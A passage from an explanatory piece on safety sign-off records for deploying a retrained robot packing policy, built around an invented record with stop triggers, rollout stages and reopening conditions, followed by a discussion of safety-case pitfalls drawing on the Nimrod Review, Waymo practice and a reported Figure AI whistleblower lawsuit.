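The rates for stages 2 and 3 assume that no collision happened in the preceding 1,000 and 4,000 picks, respectively, and that any collision would have been noticed. A supervisor watches every pick in the first stage. Later stages rely on the arm's force sensor to detect contacts, so the testers should check beforehand that it does.

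The record also lists the events that end the candidate's work without a meeting.

| Stop trigger (invented) | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| The arm touches anything except the items, tote and tray, or an item lands off the bench | The baseline takes over |
| Ten or more picks fail in a block of 100 | The baseline takes over |
| The arm keeps moving while any part of a person is inside the marked area | The arm stops, and no version may run |

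The last response is different because the baseline depends on the same scanner. If the scanner has missed a hand, switching to older weights doesn't protect anyone.

The limit of ten failures is a compromise, because a lower limit would catch a bad policy sooner but would also stop a good one more often. If the candidate really fails 3% of its picks in standard light, as in the trials, it has only about a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm during the ten blocks of the first stage. If it is no better than the baseline, which failed 11% of the time, each block has about a two-thirds chance of stopping it.

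Any packer may stop the robot, but only the approver may restart the candidate. A stop doesn't have to end the release. For example, if the arm brushes a lamp that someone moved into its path, she might approve a restart the same day, once the lamp is back in place and the event is on record.

### Changes that need a new sign-off

According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company repeats its analysis before it makes safety-relevant software updates, expands into new areas or introduces a new vehicle. Ando adds less obvious changes, such as a new workflow, which can change what a request means, and a different prompt or map, which can change a robot's actions even though its weights stay the same.

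The invented record states how much each change reopens.

| Change | What the company repeats |
|---|---|
| New weights, gripper model or camera model | The whole record, unless someone justifies reusing a result in writing |
| A second warehouse | Conditions of use, hazard analysis and real trials there |
| New packaging | Trials with that packaging |
| Full totes in dim light rise from 20% to 35% of picks | The estimate of failed picks, with no new trials |
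| A stop trigger | An investigation, and trials of any repair |
| Twelve months since the last approval | A check of light, calibration, finger pads and order mix, and a short set of trials |

The last row covers changes that nobody decides to make. Lamps fade, and a supplier may gradually make a box thinner. An expiry date means someone has to check for these changes even if the robot seems to be working well.

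### The invented record on one page

The full record's attachments include the trial results, recordings and ranked list of untested conditions. The approver signs this page, which allows a narrower range of items than the original ODD because no trial used an item heavier than 500 g.

| Part | Entry (all invented) |
|---|---|
| Release | Retrained packing policy, with weights and settings identified by hash, on the listed arms |
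| Conditions of use | Cardboard and plastic items of 50 to 500 g, one tote, 100 to 700 lux, one fixed instruction, nobody inside the marked area |
| Simulation | Used to choose real trials; no simulated result counts towards a pass |
| Real trials, standard light | 49 of 50 with a sparse tote, 48 of 50 with a full tote |
| Real trials, dim light | 47 of 50 with a sparse tote, **39 of 50 with a full tote** |
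| Collisions | None in 200 trials |
| Baseline on the same layouts | 45, 44, 44 and 46 of 50, in the same order |
| Main gaps | Foil (8 trials), items over 500 g, restart from an unusual pose |
| Do-not-deploy list | Dim light with a full tote: baseline. Foil and heavy items: packer. Unusual pose: staff first return the arm to its start position. Person in the marked area: scanner stops the arm |
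| Failure recordings | All 400 trials numbered and present; 12 lack force data |
| Decision | **Deploy with limits.** Approved for three conditions, but only standard light until the site can detect a full tote |
| Rollout | 100 picks a day, then 300, then 700 |
| Stop triggers | Any collision or item off the bench; 10 failures in a block of 100; arm moving with a person in the marked area |
| Dissent | Test lead wants a packer instead of the baseline in dim light with a full tote; 50 new layouts due within a month |
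| Waiver | Missing force data, 30 days |
| Reopened by | Any change on the attached list, or after 12 months |
| Signatures | Test lead, site safety engineer, shift manager, approver |

### Whether the paperwork makes anyone safer

A tidy page like this can also make people overconfident that a system is safe. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had completed a safety case that should have identified the danger. The Nimrod Review, Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry of 2009, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise.

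Someone at the packing bench could easily reason the same way, since the baseline has worked there without hurting anyone. The sign-off record is partly protected against this because it rests on counts and on rules set beforehand. A result of 39 in 50 is harder to explain away than a paragraph of argument. But people still choose which conditions to test and what counts as serious harm, and an author who expects a good result may make those choices in the policy's favor.

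*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges this concern about confirmation bias, citing the criticism that developers often put a safety case together afterwards and highlight the favourable evidence. Waymo addresses this by having a separate team write the case, according to its 2025 paper. Certified safety experts who didn't develop or run the test methods lead the writing. The people responsible for those methods check that the text describes their work correctly, and another internal reviewer looks for bias.

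This arrangement stops people from assessing their own work, but everyone in it still works for Waymo and has an interest in the release. UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, calls for an independent assessment of the safety case. But independence isn't enough by itself. Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod project's independent adviser had failed to check the work properly.

A reviewer is more useful when given a task that leaves visible results. In the invented company, an engineer from another project recalculates every interval from the raw trial data, watches 20 randomly chosen recordings and writes the strongest case against the release. The company could also plant an error in her copy, such as a 49 in place of the 39, to see whether she finds it. It is also useful to count how often the record has changed a decision. If ten releases in a row went out without a limit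 or a delay, probably nobody was using the record.

Even a careful author needs an employer who will accept bad news. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his allegations that the company dismissed several of his safety concerns in its hurry to reach the market and fired him days after he raised concerns with executives. According to Yang and colleagues, he also claims that the robots could strike with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

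Gruendel's allegations also concern a safety plan. Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Gruendel says he prepared the plan for a presentation to two prospective investors and warned executives not to weaken it. He claims that Figure AI "gutted" it in the same month that the company closed a large investment round. Figure AI says that it dismissed him for poor performance, that his allegations are false and that it will discredit them in court. The case appears to be unresolved, and Yang and colleagues still described his claims as allegations in 2026.

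Whichever account is right, signed and dated versions of such a plan would let a court compare what investors saw with what the company later kept. The invented company likewise gives every signatory a copy of the record and its hash, so the test lead can prove the record contained his objection even if someone later deletes it.
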